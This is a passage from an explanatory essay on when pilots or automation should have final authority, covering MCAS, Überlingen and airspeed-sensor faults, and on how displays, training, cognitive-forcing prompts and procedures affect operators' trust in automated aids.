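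The temporary overrides also differed. The Lufthansa captain could feel that he had to hold the stick back, and the other pilot knew it too. The Lion Air captain had to make a new correction every few seconds while the column shook, and the first officer may not have known about these corrections. A temporary override gives a crew time to investigate only if someone is free to do so, and it continues after a change of pilot only if the pilot taking over knows what to keep doing.

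### Who should have the final say?

Some people think that the operator should always have final authority. The best argument is that automation can be wrong in ways that its own sensors cannot reveal. On the Lufthansa flight, two sensors gave matching but wrong readings, so the computers could not detect the error, but the crew could see that the aircraft was descending without cause. Operators can also use information that the computer doesn't receive, such as news of a recent repair. If regulators hold a captain responsible for an aircraft, it also seems unfair to install a function that the captain can't stop or doesn't know about.

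Überlingen is the best evidence against giving operators the final say in every case. A person may choose the wrong source, and may not have time to choose at all. Whether an operator's right to override improves the result depends on how often the automation is right when the two disagree. Call this share *q*. In such conflicts, suppose the operator follows a share *H* of the automation's right instructions and a share *F* of its wrong ones, and that following a wrong instruction is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The two arrangements do equally well when:

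*q* / (1 − *q*) = *k* × (1 − *F*) / (1 − *H*)

If *q* is higher than this, the automation should have the final say. Suppose an operator follows 80 per cent of right instructions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If ignoring a right instruction is as harmful as following a wrong one, the automation should have the final say when it is right in more than 78 per cent of conflicts. If following a wrong instruction is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 97 per cent. Under time pressure, the operator might follow only 60 per cent of right instructions and 50 per cent of wrong ones, which would lower the threshold to 56 per cent if the two errors are equally harmful.

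The automation's overall accuracy is a bad substitute for *q* because it mostly reflects routine cases, in which people and automation usually agree. The hypothetical monitor described earlier is right in 99 of every 100 checks. But when it reports a fault and the pilot's comparison of attitude and power shows no mismatch, it is right only about once in 100 times, so the pilot should almost never defer to it in that situation.

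The case for giving automation authority in defined emergencies is strongest when the operator can't respond, because a rule that a human must always decide would then leave no one to prevent the accident. Some F-16 and F-35 fighters have an automatic ground-collision system that compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. It warns the pilot first. If the pilot does nothing, perhaps because of unconsciousness, it flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says the system has reduced the leading cause of F-16 pilot deaths.

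Such a system still needs an accurate position, and a spoofed GPS signal could mislead it just as it misleads an airliner's terrain warning system. The automation must therefore be able to recognise the emergency from sensors that are still working, and a sensor failure puts that ability in doubt. The Airbus stall protection also had authority in a defined emergency. It activated unduly once in more than 300 million flight hours, which is an impressive record, although we can't tell from it how many stalls the protection prevented.

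Shared authority takes several forms, in which the operator and the automation do different parts of the job. A collision-avoidance system chooses the direction of a manoeuvre, and the pilots usually fly it. The older 737 trim system moves the stabiliser automatically, but a pilot can stop it by pulling the opposite way, without finding a switch or knowing the cause. The weakness of sharing authority is that the operator and the automation can work against each other, as the Lion Air captain and MCAS did.

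After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree. MCAS now pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can overcome that push with the control column alone. MCAS can still act before the pilots do, but they no longer have to diagnose the fault before they can keep the nose up.

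## Which displays, training and procedures lead to better decisions?

Boeing's changes to MCAS made a wrong diagnosis less dangerous. Most other remedies are meant to improve the diagnosis, and they work if operators accept more correct reports and reject more wrong ones. Making operators warier of every report does not achieve this, because they will reject correct reports too.

### Showing the state or giving an order

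A monitor that detects ice on an aircraft's tail can have a status display, which shows where the ice is, or a command display, which shows the pilot what to do about it. A command display saves the pilot the step of working out the response, but a wrong command can do great harm because stalls caused by ice on the wing and ice on the tail need roughly opposite recoveries.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested a status display and a command display on 27 pilots. Nine pilots used each display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice on the wing or tail. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when its information was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the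 icing was unfamiliar.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time, so these rates imply stalls on about 39 per cent of approaches overall, which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have needed to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the stall rate without it. This estimate is rough, partly because the figures do not separate the two displays, but it is well above the 70 per cent that Wickens and Dixon suggested as the point where an aid starts to help, perhaps because a wrong answer here pointed pilots to the opposite recovery.

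Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, allow an exception for emergencies in which a pilot must act at once, even at the risk of acting wrongly. This exception seems sensible, because a collision-avoidance system has to give commands when the pilot has no time for anything else, but switching off an air data unit can usually wait.

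One problem with recommendations is that they change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there, and those who also saw an explanation needed even less. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI.

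None of the designs significantly changed overall accuracy or how well people distinguished the two kinds of case, so the recommendations only shifted which errors people made. Benk and Miller treat this shift as a hidden danger, but people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so lowering their threshold for saying yes was not necessarily worse. People took 48.5 seconds per judgement when they explored the evidence, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation.

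### What raw data can and cannot do

Status displays give the monitor's conclusion rather than the individual sensor values. "Unit 3 rejected" doesn't help a crew who need to know whether units 1 and 2 have frozen. The technicians who helped Lufthansa 1829 could work that out because they had those values.

Operators with access to such values often don't look at them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The students could check its diagnoses against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes, but they had to click to see each item, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two other tasks.

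On average, the students looked at 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of them carried out the wrong repair. On earlier faults, the students who made this mistake had looked at 49 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 per cent for those who caught the error.

A screen that automatically showed the relevant readings when the alarm sounded could have helped many of the people the aid misled. About three people, a fifth of those misled, had opened every reading that could have proved the aid wrong and followed it anyway. The screen might not have helped them, because they needed to know what the readings meant.

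Independent evidence also has limits. Bragg and colleagues describe a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. A sensor fault doesn't affect a visual check, but pilots can't see the tail and must already have a reason to look. More instruments also give pilots more to read during an emergency, so a fault alert should bring up only a few readings, such as the graph of recent airspeeds described earlier, with engine power and nose attitude beside it.

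### Prompts that appear when trust looks wrong

Software can also wait until operators seem to be relying on it too much before prompting them to check its work. In Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), people flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or examine a picture themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. When a thunderstorm began, the drone's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, while people who examined the pictures themselves were still right more than 80 per cent of the time.

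An indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout, but people who got no prompts hardly changed their behaviour. They inspected by hand 15 per cent of the time before the storm and 22 per cent during it. The other participants got a prompt if they chose automatic inspection when manual was better and had recently made the same choice. The most effective prompt, the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea", raised manual inspection during the storm to 63 per cent. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had weaker effects.

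With the written prompt, people and drone together distinguished potholes from intact road significantly better than without prompts, with a *d′* of 0.92 instead of 0.38. Accuracy was 72 per cent against 60, though the differences in accuracy across the five groups were not significant. The improvement seems to have come from people switching to manual inspection more often, and there is no sign that they got better at telling when the drone was right. If people are right on 88 per cent of manual inspections and the drone on 50 per cent of automatic ones, the observed choices should give 74 per cent accuracy with the prompt and 58 without, close to the actual results.

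That was fine in a task where manual inspection was better throughout the storm. To prompt operators about sensor faults, software would need to detect when the monitor had become unreliable. In the experiment, the researchers supplied that information. Software could use a sign such as recent severe icing, but not the monitor's own confidence. Okamura and Yamada also tested only over-reliance, so they did not show whether a prompt would persuade a sceptical operator to accept a good report.

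*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes practical problems from a project in which fighter pilots supervised software flying a simulated dogfight. The display showed an estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, but that number was hard to compute and useless unless reliable. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, too fast for a pilot to follow. Some pilots asked to see the indicator of how the fight was going only when they were on the defensive.

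### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make users think before they can accept advice, by delaying it, showing it only on request or asking for a judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them by asking people which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was right three times in four.

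When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people given ordinary explanations followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With forcing, they followed it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of these cases, so forcing undid only part of the harm that bad advice caused.

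Overall accuracy was almost the same, 56 per cent with explanations and 57 with forcing. Given those figures, acceptance of right advice must have fallen from about 72 per cent with explanations to 67 with forcing, while people also rejected more of the wrong advice. Calculated with the signal detection formulas, *d′* rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing seems to have improved judgement somewhat as well as making people more sceptical. People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a good reason not to choose an interface by its popularity.

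In a newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested judging first in a more realistic setting. In classroom scenarios, 240 trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own judgement first had nearly twice the odds of choosing both correctly as those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, their odds were about 18 per cent lower. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real reduction.

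Judging first won't catch an error that the operator and the automation share. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer was visible from the start. In another, people decided first and saw it only if they disagreed:

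| Share of all decisions | AI visible from the start | AI shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice they had seen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice | None | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People made both kinds of error about visible advice less often. But they sometimes made the AI's mistake by themselves, and because they agreed with the AI, nothing prompted them to look again. Overall, they shared the AI's mistakes in 2.82 per cent of decisions rather than 2.12. A pilot's first judgement would therefore have to use evidence that the monitor lacks, such as attitude and engine power.

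Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forms of it failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence. The wording of the prompt may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewing an AI's plans missed fewer errors when the prompt directed them to the plan's assumptions than when it contained what-if questions. An instruction to "check the airspeed" is probably also too vague, because a crew can follow it by comparing two displays that get their data from the same source.

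### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Bahner and colleagues also tested whether experience of failures improves checking. They warned all their students that the aid could fail. Half then trained with an aid that caught all ten faults, and the other half with one that missed two of them. In the main session, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice that fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. The groups were tiny, apparently ten and eleven people, but the difference is large. The students who had experienced misses had also been checking more while the aid was silent, with 19 information requests a minute against 14, so they had more evidence and were not just distrustful.

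When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The untrained students had learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training, but on an aircraft the first miss could kill people.

The training did not improve how people handled diagnoses. Both groups checked them equally badly and were about equally likely to carry out the wrong repair at the end. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees experienced false diagnoses instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more while the aid was silent. Trainees seem to have learned about the specific failure they had seen. A crew who have practised with missing alerts may therefore still believe a wrong alert, so their training should include both kinds of failure.

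The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results from Bahner's group are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still missed faults. They also suggest that a verbal warning achieves much less than experiencing failures, though a warning is presumably what many operators get. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, likewise found that failures affected people's later behaviour more strongly than good experiences did. None of these studies tested whether the checking lasted for months, although a pilot may go years without a serious fault.

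### Training for surprise

Pilots practise failures in simulators, but they can often guess what is coming. Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether less predictable practice helps. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* describes how 21 airline pilots, split into two groups, each had half an hour of simulator flying. One group had predictable training with little variety, while the other had varied problems and, according to Inside Science, had to work out what was wrong as it happened.

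PsyPost (2018) reports that the second group used throttle and airspeed more effectively in a later surprise test. This is encouraging for such a short course, but the test measured how well pilots controlled the aircraft, not whether they would recognize a wrong sensor report. A next experiment could use the same method but freeze sometimes one sensor and sometimes two, so that pilots could not learn a single answer.

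Other courses teach pilots to manage shock. In a trial published by EASA, airline pilots who learned a technique for dealing with startle collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. That could help with sensor faults, where crews often act before looking at the evidence. In *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2024), ten airline pilots said in interviews that such a method was useful and reduced stress on real flights, but interviews cannot show whether it improved their decisions.

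### Why pilots set pitch and thrust first

Another approach is to make the judgement about the sensor matter less. In Barthe's unreliable-airspeed procedure, a crew in danger first sets a memorised pitch (nose attitude) and engine thrust, which together largely determine the aircraft's speed at a given weight, altitude and flap setting.

On the invented aircraft, sensors A and B read 250 knots while C reads 234. If C is right and the pilots fly by A and B, they may let the aircraft slow towards a stall. If C is wrong and they fly by it, they may speed up too much. Setting a known pitch and thrust is safe in both cases, so the pilots can do it without knowing which is more likely. They can do it even when the report is probably false, but they need better evidence to switch off a sensor.

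The procedure also delays the diagnosis until a better time. In a 2026 simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, stronger startle was associated with slower information processing, so the first seconds after an alarm are a bad time to compare instruments. The procedure keeps the aircraft safe in the meantime, and once the aircraft is steady, the crew can look up the speed it should have and use that as an independent check on all three sensors.

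The evidence may disappear before the crew reaches the checklist, as it did at Perth. If the pilot who isn't flying reads out and notes the three airspeeds early, the crew will still have them when they need them.

Setting pitch and thrust does not help if the pilots cannot hold the attitude. On Lufthansa 1829 and the Superjet, false angle-of-attack readings made the automation push the nose down. Airbus's procedure for that fault, switching off two air data units, also spares the crew from diagnosing it. Procedures cannot help if the crew does not begin them, as on Air France 447.

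### What the rules require

Regulators require alerts for many failures but say much less about how well a monitor must detect them. The main US rule on alerts for airliner crews, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations, requires warnings and cautions to engage at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The rule took its present form in 2010 and does not automatically apply to older designs. At Brisbane, a crew missed a red speed flag that had no accompanying sound or other non-visual cue.

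Under the same section, designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. If a crew suppress a faulty alert, the aircraft must clearly show that the alert is suppressed. This requirement covers deliberate suppression, but it is less clear whether it also covers a warning that stops because a computer has rejected the warning's input, as happened with the stall warning on Air France 447.

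Section 25.1326 requires an amber light when the heating of a pitot probe is off or has failed. The light is useful, but it monitors the heater rather than the airspeed reading, so a probe with a working heater and a blocked drain hole would not trigger it. A broader rule, section 25.1309, requires aircraft to inform crews of unsafe system conditions so that the crews can correct them.

For cars, United Nations Regulation No. 157 addresses sensors more directly. It covers automated lane-keeping systems that let drivers stop watching the road under certain conditions. These systems must check themselves for failures and confirm their performance at all times. They must also detect conditions that shorten the range of their sensors and compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back. After prompting the driver to take over, a system must normally wait at least ten seconds before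 starting an emergency stop, but it may start sooner after a severe failure.

The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and Tesla's FSD requires constant supervision anyway. NHTSA is investigating FSD's visibility monitor as a possible safety defect. None of these aviation or UN rules sets a minimum share of bad sensors that a monitor must catch, so a manufacturer can meet the duty to alert with a monitor that misses many of them.

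### One airspeed alert

Suppose the invented aircraft has just climbed through severe icing when its monitor rejects sensor C. As calculated earlier, the chance that C is healthy and A and B have both frozen is one in four, so of 400 such alerts, 300 would be right and 100 wrong.

Crews who accept the alert switch off C and fly by A and B, while those who reject it treat all three sensors as doubtful and fly by the tables. Some crews first compare C with the speed expected from attitude and power, and accept the alert only if the two don't match. This check finds a mismatch for 90 per cent of faulty sensors and 4.5 per cent of healthy ones. All the other crews accept the alert, except in the general-warning row, where half of them reject it.

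The shares of crews who compare are guesses, chosen to reflect the direction of the experimental results. Rejecting a right alert counts as 1 unit of harm and accepting a wrong one as 10:

| Remedy | Crews who compare | Right alerts accepted, of 300 | Wrong alerts accepted, of 100 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: "Airspeed C rejected" | 20% | 294 | 81 | 816 |
| Command: "Switch off C" | 10% | 297 | 90 | 903 |
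| General warning to be sceptical | 20% | 174 | 41 | 536 |
| Recent readings of A, B and C, with power and attitude | 50% | 285 | 52 | 535 |
| Training with false diagnoses | 60% | 282 | 43 | 448 |
| Prompt after icing: "Compare C with attitude and power" | 70% | 279 | 33 | 351 |
| Estimate the speed before seeing the verdict | 80% | 276 | 24 | 264 |
| Set pitch and thrust, then compare with the tables | 90% | 273 | 14 | 167 |

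The warning and the display of recent readings lead to almost the same total harm, but the warning makes crews reject 111 more correct alerts. After a few months of that, crews might well stop listening to the monitor, an effect the total doesn't include. The table also doesn't account for time. Estimating the speed before seeing the verdict could be dangerous if the aircraft is already slowing, whereas setting pitch and thrust makes the aircraft safe while the crew compare.

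The alerting rule affects whether the crew notice the alert in the first place. The monitor has already stopped using C, so a crew who miss the alert will go on flying by A and B, just as if they had accepted it. Adding a sound to the message would give them a better chance of noticing it and making a decision.

All the rows depend on the comparison being accurate, and icing can make it inaccurate. Ice on the wings adds drag, so the aircraft may fly more slowly than the tables predict, making a healthy C seem to read too low. If that happened to 45 per cent of healthy sensors instead of 4.5, crews using the best procedure in the table would accept about 51 of the 100 wrong alerts instead of 14. They would do better to also check the recent readings, since ice on the wings does not explain why the readings from A and B have stopped changing.
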